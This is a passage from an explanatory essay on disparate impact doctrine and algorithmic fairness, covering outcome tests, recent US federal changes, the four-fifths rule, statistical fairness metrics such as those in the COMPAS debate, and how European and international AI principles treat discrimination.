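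The reason is that a bar affects the marginal applicant, the weakest person whom the recruiter will still hire, while a success rate is an average over everyone hired, including people far above the bar. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. If *p* is an applicant's chance of doing well and *t* is the bar, then:

selection rate = share of the group with *p* ≥ *t*

success rate = average of *p* among those with *p* ≥ *t*

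Both rates depend on *t* and on how *p* is spread within the group. An analyst who sees only these rates can't infer *t* without knowing or assuming something about that spread.

In the table, comparing selection rates would have given the right answer, since the fair recruiter hires half of each group and the biased one hires half of the men and a quarter of the women. But this works only because equal shares of men and women happen to have at least a 50% chance. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) construct two situations with the same results to show that comparing search rates and comparing how often searches find contraband can both fail. In each, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. Red drivers appear to be the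 victims on both measures. In one situation they are, because police search red drivers at a 30% chance of contraband and blue drivers only at 35%. In the other, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so the bias is against blue drivers.

The two situations differ in how easily officers can tell the guilty from the innocent. In the second, blue drivers' chances of carrying contraband vary more, so officers can pick out likely carriers and rule out unlikely ones. Simoiu and colleagues regard such differences as quite ordinary. For example, innocent members of a minority who expect bad treatment may be as nervous as guilty ones, which makes the two hard to distinguish.

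Economists have tried to repair the outcome test by adding assumptions, as Knowles, Persico and Todd did in 2001 with a model in which drivers and police respond to each other. Drivers weigh what they gain by carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the effort of searching. If searches of one group became more likely to find contraband, officers would search that group more and its members would carry less. Once everyone has adjusted, the success rate of searches equals the minimum chance of a find that officers require before searching, and the outcome test works. Critics replied that this requires rational drivers who know exactly how likely a search is. The model fits hiring even less well, because applicants can't improve their job skills as quickly as drivers can stop carrying contraband.

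Simoiu and colleagues instead estimated the bars directly. Their threshold test assumes that the chances in each group follow a particular family of curves, and that a driver's race shifts the curve in a consistent way across police departments, so data from one department can inform the estimates for others. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest departments in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory.

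Even a perfect estimate of the bar would miss some discrimination. The threshold test detects what economists call taste-based discrimination, where a decision-maker applies a different bar to each group. It would not flag an officer who treats a driver's race as a clue to guilt but applies the same bar to everybody, although US law generally forbids that too. Adjusting for more variables can also hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods in order to exclude their residents by race. An analyst who compares only borrowers from the same neighbourhood will find no discrimination, because the lender uses neighbourhood to discriminate.

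Inferring an aim from results requires assumptions about the population and the decision rule. Economists write these assumptions down. A judge who infers a motive from a disparity and a weak excuse also makes assumptions, such as that the employer knew about the disparity and would have dropped a useless requirement if it had no wish to exclude anyone. But some employers keep such a requirement out of laziness, or because they copied it from a competitor.

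### The federal turn of 2025 and 2026

The current US administration began by attacking disparate impact in general. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, told agencies to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible" and to reconsider pending cases and court-approved settlements that relied on it. *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, by Allen and Timko, reports that the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact at the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. Agency rules matter so much under Title VI, Banks and colleagues explain, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue for disparate impact under it, which left enforcement to the agencies.

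In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Supreme Court considered a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had rewritten in 1982 to cover discriminatory results. The Court held that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority was turning an effects test into a purpose test.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, did much the same for employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the claim that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another. If disparities alone expose employers to liability, they will adjust their decisions by race to stay safe, and the government may not pressure them into doing what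 it could not lawfully do itself. The Office therefore adopted Scalia's evidentiary reading and called for three corrections to the EEOC's approach:

1. *Business necessity.* The employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related.
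2. *Causation.* The claimant must show, from the first filing onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
3. *Alternatives.* The claimant must produce evidence of an available practice that has less disparate impact and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

These corrections make sense if a disparity is evidence of motive. Any plausible business reason weakens the inference of a bad motive, and an employer who rejects an equally good alternative looks more suspicious when it is just as cheap than when it is expensive. But the first correction is very hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost because of a diploma rule and aptitude tests. The Office replies that Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its tests pointed to a serious risk of intentional discrimination.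 That suspicion is fair, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on it. The presumption also fits awkwardly with the 1991 statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a challenged practice is job related.

The Office also declared part of the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines unlawful. The guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Validation normally requires a study of whether the procedure predicts or reflects job performance. The Office complained that just documenting one kind of study involves 34 "essential" requirements.

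The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives target dates of November 2026 for a final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but the agency does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. In July it also announced a proposal to end the annual reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex (EEOC 2026). According to the law firm Seyfarth, the vote was 2–1. The dissenting commissioner argued that disparate impact analyses need such data, and the chair responded by citing the Office's opinion. In October the commission also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction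 and arrest record guidance*). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

None of this changes Title VII. An opinion from the Office does not bind courts and cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 amendments, as Banks and colleagues point out. The National Law Review adds that withdrawing the guidelines would leave employers liable but remove the standard method of proving that a screener is job related. It also notes that courts may keep using the guidelines' principles. The longer-term risk to the doctrine is that the Supreme Court could revisit *Griggs*, and lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the opinion as groundwork for asking it to do so.

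Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Allen and Timko list California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois as having recently written liability for discriminatory effects into their laws or regulations, and the Illinois law applies specifically to AI. New Jersey's rules contradict the Office's third correction almost exactly, because a claimant there can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative even if it is less effective. An employer in New Jersey could therefore use a screener that satisfies the Justice Department but violates state law.

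### When the decision-maker is an AI system

The Office's opinion does not discuss AI, but its reading has odd results when software makes the decisions. Banks and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model predicts which borrowers will default. The model has no data on race, but it relies on proxies such as where people shop, bank and live, so it rejects more Black applicants. Nobody at the lender wanted this, and the model has no intent to discriminate. On the evidentiary reading, the claim should fail because no discriminatory motive lies behind the disparity. Banks and colleagues call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI systems and regard disparate impact as the main legal framework that can deal with such cases.

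This goes a little too far, because people still choose and deploy the model. An employer can pick a screener because it rejects women, and a disparity might help expose that. The motive is then the employer's, and the evidence has to connect the employer to the result. If the disparity comes from something the model learned that nobody asked for, as with the résumé template, there may be no such connection.

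The substantive reading, which treats a disparity as a wrong in itself, does not require a motive. The employer has to justify the disparity whatever its cause, so nobody needs to settle whether a model can have a motive or whether its learned objective would count as one.

The claimant may still lose. The lender will argue that its model is accurate, and it may be right. Banks and colleagues observe that in the civil rights era, barriers like Duke Power's tended to produce both mistakes and disparities, so removing them often improved accuracy and fairness together. But a model that gets better at detecting the effects of inequality can become more accurate while the disparity grows. If disparate impact law targets only pointless barriers, the lender has a good defence, because an accurate model is not pointless. If the law also addresses inherited disadvantage, as Primus's history suggests,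 accuracy should not settle the matter, though the doctrine gives judges little guidance on how to weigh accuracy against that disadvantage.

The evidentiary reading also creates a problem for employers who try to fix a disparity. Suppose the sales company tests its screener, sees that it favours white applicants, and retrains it to narrow the gap. Banks and colleagues warn that a court following *Ricci* and *Callais* could treat the retraining as racial discrimination. They think courts should not do so, and cite Pauline Kim's argument that such corrections do not classify anyone by race. The only motive a court could find would be the company's wish to reduce the disparity, since no one involved had made a decision with race in mind before the test.

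Leaving the screener alone could be risky as well. On the Office's account, a court can infer a bad motive when a company refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity, and a company would usually learn of such an alternative from an audit. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years. They still advise employers to keep collecting the data, because private claimants and states can sue. But if the evidentiary reading were the only law, a company might well be safer not knowing what its screener does.

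## How disparate impact became a number

An employer checking its screener needs to know how large a gap between two groups must be before it matters. *Griggs* set no threshold, but federal agencies chose one in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines to decide which employers to examine more closely. Computer scientists later used the same threshold to define a property that software either has or lacks.

### The four-fifths rule

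In the EEOC (2024) edition of the guidelines, agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' name for a substantial disparity. The agencies explained the arithmetic a year after adopting the rule, in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*:

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

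In their example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian ratio indicates adverse impact.

The agencies called this a "rule of thumb" and said it was not a legal definition. They denied that it tolerated up to 20% discrimination, since a claimant could still prove discrimination in other ways. Failing the rule did not by itself break the law, since an employer could still validate its selection procedure.

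The agencies also gave examples where the ratio is misleading. An employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, for a ratio of 0.67. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, women would have had twice the men's rate, so the agencies would not act on these numbers alone. In another example, a rule against hiring people with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people nationally. The ratio of pass rates, 90% to 96%, is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat the rule as having an adverse impact.

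### The significance test

The guidelines dealt with such cases by also considering statistical significance. A gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a gap that breaks the rule may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both groups really had the same selection rate. For two groups with *n₁* and *n₂* applicants and selection rates *r₁* and *r₂*, a common version is:

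z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here *r* is the overall selection rate. The denominator is roughly the gap that chance would typically produce, so *z* is the actual gap as a multiple of that. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose a company interviews 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The overall rate is 68/200 = 0.34, the denominator is 0.067, and *z* = 0.12/0.067 ≈ 1.79. A larger company interviews 900 of 1,000 men and 850 of 1,000 women. Its overall rate is 0.875, its denominator is 0.0148, and *z* = 0.05/0.0148 ≈ 3.4.

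| | Men | Women | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller company | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.70 | Fails | 1.79 | No |
| Larger company | 900 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 | 0.94 | Passes | 3.4 | Yes |

The two tests disagree about both companies because the ratio measures the size of the gap, while *z* measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. If the smaller company had ten times as many applicants and the same rates, its ratio would still be 0.70, but *z* would be about 5.7.

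The agencies preferred the ratio for everyday use because a significance test often misses a large, real difference when few people apply. Courts have generally given more weight to significance, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022). This causes problems when software screens huge numbers of people. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women apply and the screener passes 50% of the men and 49% of the women, the difference is statistically significant (*z* is about 3.2), though few people would call it serious. An employer needs both the ratio and the significance test, and has to judge what to do when they conflict.

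The federal government is abandoning the guidelines, and its personnel office, OPM, has already deleted references to them from its hiring regulations. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) predicts that statistics will remain central to employment lawsuits, because claimants' lawyers routinely rely on them.

### From a rule of thumb to a property of software

To a computer scientist, the sales company's screener is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes such as "interview" and "reject". Write *A* for an applicant's group, *Ŷ* for the decision (1 for an interview, 0 for a rejection) and *Y* for how the applicant would really turn out (1 for success, 0 for failure). The simplest fairness measure is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires the same selection rate in every group:

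P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women)

The four-fifths rule is a looser version of this, since it lets the lower rate fall to 80% of the higher one.

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formally defined statistical parity and argued that it was not enough. One of their examples is a firm that deliberately chooses unqualified members of a minority to "justify" rejecting the group later. Some firms apparently do a milder version of this when hiring, making sure to interview enough minority candidates but taking less care to invite the best ones. The problem can also arise by accident. If the most talented students in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance, a recruiter who doesn't know this and selects for economics can take equal shares of both communities but choose the wrong people from one of them.

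Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Let *M(x)* be the probability that applicant *x* gets an interview, and let *d(x, y)* measure how different *x* and *y* are for the purposes of the job, from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, the requirement is:

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If the distance *d* between two applicants is 0.1, their chances of an interview can differ by at most ten percentage points. But somebody has to supply *d*, which means deciding how similar applicants are as salespeople. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Demographic parity needs only a few counts, which probably helps explain why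 it became much more common.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, took the legal rule itself as their starting point. They acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that business necessity can excuse a disparity. For their own purposes they then adopted a formula, and said that a data set "has disparate impact" if:

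P(Ŷ = 1 | minority) / P(Ŷ = 1 | majority) ≤ 0.8

Feldman and colleagues wanted to check a company's software without seeing inside it. In their set-up, Alice runs an algorithm that decides whom to hire, and Bob, who has the data it uses but cannot examine the algorithm, has to verify that it does not have disparate impact. They reasoned that if nobody can work out an applicant's sex from those data, no algorithm can use them to treat the sexes very differently.

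The smaller company's figures show how this works. Bob looks only at the decisions and guesses that everyone who got an interview is a man and everyone else is a woman. He is wrong about the 60% of men whom the company rejected and the 28% of women whom it interviewed, so his average error is (0.60 + 0.28)/2 = 0.44. Guessing blindly would give 0.50. If the company had only just reached the four-fifths line, with 35% of men and 28% of women, his average error would have been 0.465. In general, where the company selects a share *β* of the minority, the critical error is:

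1/2 − β/8

So if every method of guessing sex from the permitted data has an average error above 0.465, no screener that uses only those data and interviews 28% of women can break the four-fifths rule. This result is stronger than a check on one screener because it holds whatever the screener was trained to predict, such as promotions, sales or culture fit. But Bob cannot try every method, so in practice the certificate is only as reliable as his best guesser, and it covers only the data he checked.

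Feldman and colleagues proposed repairing data that fail the test by altering the permitted variables until they no longer reveal the group, while trying to preserve their other information. In the sales company's case, the repair might adjust the distances between home and office so that they could not be used to predict race.

The next well-known measure uses information about how people turn out. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to adjust any trained predictor to meet a criterion of this kind, and illustrated it with FICO credit scores. Equalised odds, the fuller version, requires the decision to be equally accurate for each group, both among people who would succeed and among people who would not:

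P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = women)

The first line is equivalent to comparing false negative rates, or how often applicants who would succeed are rejected. The second compares false positive rates, or how often applicants who would fail get an interview. Unlike demographic parity, equalised odds lets a company select a larger share of men than of women if a larger share of the men would succeed.

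A score is calibrated if, among applicants who score 0.7, about 70% of the men and 70% of the women succeed, and likewise for every other score. For yes-or-no decisions, the closest equivalent is the positive predictive value, the share of selected people who succeed. Economists compare this share across groups in the outcome test, which they use to look for bias in police searches.

### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

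A system can satisfy one of these reasonable-sounding measures while clearly violating another, as a public argument over COMPAS showed in 2016. COMPAS was a score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they reoffended over two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score.

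Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both calculations were correct, but ProPublica was comparing false positive rates and Northpointe was comparing positive predictive values.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the connection in 2017 with a short piece of algebra. Take *n* people, a share *p* of whom have the outcome that the system predicts. This share is called the base rate. Write FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then:

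true positives = n · p · (1 − FNR)

false positives = n · (1 − p) · FPR

PPV is the true positives divided by all the positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line by the first, setting the result equal to that ratio and solving for FPR gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, except in trivial cases such as a system that never produces a false positive. Suppose someone could know which applicants to the sales company would win promotion, and that half of the men would and a fifth of the women would. The screener has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 for both sexes.

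| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Would win promotion | 1,000 | 400 |
| Would win promotion and get an interview | 700 | 280 |
| Would not win promotion but get an interview | 175 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 700/875 = 0.8 | 280/350 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 175/1,000 = 0.175 | 70/1,600 ≈ 0.044 |
| Selection rate | 43.75% | 17.5% |

The screener's interview offers are equally reliable for both sexes, and it selects 70% of the future successes in each. But it violates equalised odds, and its impact ratio is 0.40, half of what the four-fifths rule requires. The company could raise the women's false positive rate to the men's 0.175 by interviewing another 210 women who would not win promotion. The women's PPV would then drop from 0.8 to 0.5, and recruiters might learn to distrust the screener's recommendations of women.

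In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Putting those base rates into the identity with each group's own PPV and FNR gives almost exactly the false positive rates that ProPublica reported. The difference in false positive rates therefore could not have shown on its own that Northpointe had built the score to be harsher on Black defendants. The difference could still have been harmful, because a false positive in Florida could mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended. At the sales company, a false positive means an undeserved interview, so the men benefit from having more of them. The choice of which error to equalise therefore depends on who suffers from it, even though the algebra is the same in both cases.

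Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. Except in special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction, a calibrated score cannot also have equal average errors across groups. Meding points out that this allows what researchers call "fairness hacking", in which a company computes a dozen measures, some of which are bound to disagree, and publishes the one on which its system looks fair.

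### What the translation left out

A lawyer who reads that a data set "has disparate impact" would expect that someone had identified a practice, heard the employer's reasons and considered alternatives. Watkins and colleagues therefore object to this use of the term, and argue that computer scientists treat one small part of the doctrine as the whole.

When disparate impact became a ratio, the focus on a particular practice was the first thing lost. A ratio can be calculated for one stage of hiring or for the whole process, and somebody has to choose which. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written promotion exam at 68% of the white candidates' rate, but the state then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The exam therefore failed the four-fifths rule even though the whole process passed it. Under the guidelines, agencies were supposed to look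 first at the whole process and usually stop there if it showed no disparity. The Supreme Court held that the overall promotion rates were no defence against claims by candidates whom the exam had excluded.

The software version also dropped the justification step. Under the guidelines, a low ratio led to an inquiry into whether the procedure was valid.

The formula also leaves out the search for less discriminatory alternatives, because these are procedures the employer did not use. The guidelines told employers to look for such alternatives as part of any validation study and, if two procedures served them about equally well, to use the one with the smaller impact. In lending, according to Watkins and colleagues, a bank that finds a less discriminatory model while preparing its defence has to switch to it and should then assess the new model from the beginning. The closest equivalent in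 Feldman and colleagues' paper is the repair, which changes the data until the ratio is acceptable. The repair may produce a good alternative, but the ratio does not show whether the repaired screener still picks people who can sell.

Finally, the result depends on the choice of comparison group. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), 15 of the 405 teachers hired over two years by a suburban district near St. Louis were Black. If the relevant labour market included the city, 15.4% of available teachers were Black and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7% and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which market was right. Feldman and colleagues avoided this question by using whatever people are in the data set. They said so in a footnote, where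 they also noted that their definition ignores statistical significance. Under that definition, an employer whose advertisements discourage women from applying could have a perfect ratio, because those women are missing from its data, although the guidelines specifically mention employers that discourage applicants.

A smaller change, in the comparison group, also affects who gets protection. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while Feldman and colleagues compare each minority with the majority. Suppose a screener selects 30% of the majority, 50% of one minority and 28% of another. Under the guidelines, the second minority's ratio is 28/50 = 0.56 and the majority's is 30/50 = 0.60, so both indicate adverse impact. Under the newer definition, the two minorities' ratios are 50/30 = 1.67 and 28/30 = 0.93, so neither indicates adverse impact.

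The original papers are only partly to blame for this. Dwork and colleagues had argued against relying on parity, and Feldman and colleagues had mentioned several of the omissions. Much of the damage came later, when programmers built the formula into free software for testing models. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven such toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Together the toolkits had at least 600,000 downloads, though that is a crude measure of how many people used them. One of them, Aequitas, also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, for which the 1978 rule provides no basis. Another, Audit-AI, described the ratio as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then borrowed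 80% from an IBM toolkit.

### The fit with European law

European law has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not, on the face of it, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could comply. But it added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the national court.

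Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed the European case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that judges had set no consistent threshold for a disparity and had often relied on intuition or common sense to decide whom to compare and how much difference was too much. They argued that this flexibility is partly deliberate, because what counts as unequal depends on the setting. For the same reason, they thought a programmer could not decide what is unequal by writing a threshold into the software. But they thought statistics could give judges more consistent evidence, and proposed a measure they called conditional demographic disparity.

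The measure starts by comparing a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances. Suppose the sales company is filling two kinds of job:

| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Field sales | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 |
| Telephone sales | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 |

Women make up 59% of the rejections (820 of 1,400) but only 30% of the interviews (180 of 600). The conditional version repeats the comparison within each job. In field sales, women are 20% of both the rejections and the interviews, and in telephone sales they are 80% of both, so the disparity disappears. The overall disparity arose because women had mostly applied for telephone sales, the job that was harder to get.

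This clears the company only if it is fair to condition on the kind of job. It would not be fair if the company had steered women towards telephone sales, just as an analyst should not adjust for neighbourhood when a lender uses neighbourhood to exclude people by race. Wachter and colleagues left that decision to the courts. Their measure restores a little of what the four-fifths formula had dropped, because somebody must name a possible explanation and defend it.

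Meding notes that "fairness" is not a specific term in EU law, and that the nearest legal idea, non-discrimination, requires judges to balance rights case by case, which no metric does. It is also unsettled how far the Court of Justice recognises intersectional discrimination, where the disadvantage affects a combined group such as older women. In the United States, the EEOC said in 1979 that employers did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women, because a procedure that was fair by race and by sex was unlikely to harm them.

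Testing combinations of characteristics brings back the problem of small numbers, because each added characteristic divides the applicants into smaller groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a fixed threshold such as four-fifths raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. He proposes changing the test with the size of the group and saying when a group is too small for any conclusion. The 1978 guidelines had already recommended something similar in words.

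### What goes into the measures

An auditor who wanted to compute all of these measures for the sales company would need surprisingly little information.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, demographic parity | Selection rates | Decisions, group labels |
| Significance test | Selection rates, allowing for chance | Decisions, group labels |
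| Equalised odds | Error rates | Decisions, group labels, true results |
| Calibration | Success rates at each score | Scores, group labels, true results |
| Conditional demographic disparity | Shares of rejections and acceptances within each category | Decisions, group labels, one explanatory variable |

None of these tests takes the system's objective as an input, whether that means the employer's purpose, the target the developers specified or what the screener actually learned. This was largely intentional. Feldman and colleagues describe their certification as "indifferent to Alice's intentions", and saw an advantage in letting companies keep their algorithms secret. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on how predictions, true outcomes and group membership are related, and they examined what tests of this kind cannot reveal. Even the similarity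 rule of Dwork and colleagues, which does require a judgement about the task, lets the company pursue any goal within the rule's limits. An outsider can therefore test a company it has no reason to trust, which is useful when the software is proprietary.

Some newer methods examine how a model produces its scores. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one variable and penalises it on another, so the biases cancel out and the selection rates are equal. To detect this, he and his co-workers calculate how much each variable contributed to each person's score, then train a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. This test comes closer to the learned objective than any ratio does, but it can still only detect differences between groups. It would miss the screener that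 follows the résumé template if men and women used the template equally often. It might also flag a sound screener for a warehouse job, since lifting ability would contribute differently to men's and women's scores.

Equalised odds and calibration do not test the objective, even though they require true results. For the sales company, the true results are the same promotion records that the developers trained the screener to predict. If managers had kept passing good women over, a screener that predicted their decisions perfectly would make no errors for either sex, so it would satisfy equalised odds exactly.

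## How AI principles and laws adopted tests of outputs

Governments and international bodies began drafting principles for AI in about 2018, when most of the fairness measures were only a few years old. The drafters took the ban on discrimination from existing law and added it to lists of properties a good AI system should have. Most of these lists include no statistical test. Numerical tests appear mainly in American legislation, while the European Union's main rule on bias covers the data developers use.

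### The European guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer groups to write ethics guidelines for AI. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that they had six months for a first draft and three more for the final version, which they had to adopt by consensus. They did not always share a vocabulary, and computer scientists and ethicists meant different things by "bias". Deciding to start from fundamental rights was an important step towards agreement.

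Non-discrimination got from the law into a developer's checklist in four steps:

1. *A right.* Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, disability and age.
2. *A principle.* Drawing on the Charter and on human rights law generally, the experts adopted four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.
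3. *A requirement.* From these they derived seven requirements. In the order of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.
4. *A set of questions.* An assessment list turned each requirement into questions for developers. The experts tested the list with volunteers and presented a final version in July 2020.

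Non-discrimination is fifth of the seven, but the experts described all of them as equally important.

Much of the law remained after these steps. The experts warned that biased data could lead to direct or indirect discrimination, and a footnote cited the definitions in Directive 2000/78, the EU law on equal treatment at work. They also wrote that fairness requires means to be proportionate to ends, which resembles the justification stage of an indirect discrimination case. But they wrote that equality requires that an AI system's operations "cannot generate unfairly biased outputs". The word "unfairly" leaves room for an employer's reasons, but the requirement now applies to the output.

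The experts went further in one sentence, noting that bias can come from the way people develop a system as well as from its data, and suggesting oversight to examine "the system's purpose, constraints, requirements and decisions". At the sales company, this could mean asking why the developers chose promotion within three years as the target. Such oversight would cover the deployer's purpose and the specified objective, and the word "decisions" might lead a careful reviewer to examine the learned objective too. But the experts said only that developers "could" do this, and did not describe what a reviewer should look for.

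The assessment list gave more direction on measurement, with questions about which definition of fairness the developers had chosen and whether they had metrics to test it. The sales company could have chosen between demographic parity and equalised odds based on which made its screener look better.

In December 2018, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used the words "Ethical Purpose" in the title of the first main chapter of its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, but it dropped them in the final version. This is weak evidence that the experts lost interest in purposes, because the draft used the phrase for respecting rights and values in general. Smuha attributes the rewriting of that part to comments on the draft. Many of the more than 500 people who commented thought the draft confused law with ethics, so a small group of lawyers went through it to separate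 the two.

The experts did argue about machines with aims of their own. According to Smuha, no subject caused more discussion than artificial general intelligence and "artificial moral agents", which the draft defined as systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them. The experts debated whether such systems were a real risk until the final hour of the final meeting. Smuha does not connect this debate with the work on bias.

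### The OECD and NIST

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Under both versions, everyone involved in an AI system should respect human rights and democratic values throughout the system's life, and non-discrimination and equality are listed as examples. The 2024 revision moved these two to the front of the list and added a recommendation for safeguards against uses outside a system's intended purpose. Neither version defines discrimination or includes a measure of it, so the principles are not an output test.

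In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives", which the EU later used in the AI Act. The OECD thereby accepted that a system can have objectives nobody wrote down. It did not connect this to non-discrimination, for example by asking developers to find out what those objectives are.

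The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part that describes trustworthy systems, has seven characteristics, the last of which is "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST divides bias into three categories:

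- *Systemic bias* can be in datasets, in an organisation's norms and procedures, or in the society that uses the system.
- *Computational and statistical bias* often comes from samples that do not represent the population.
- *Human-cognitive bias* concerns how people interpret a system's output, or how they think about its purposes and functions.

NIST adds that each of these can occur without prejudice, partiality or discriminatory intent, so an organisation still has to look for bias even if it is satisfied that nobody meant any harm. NIST also warns that comparing results between groups is not enough, because bias is "broader than demographic balance" and a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced between groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

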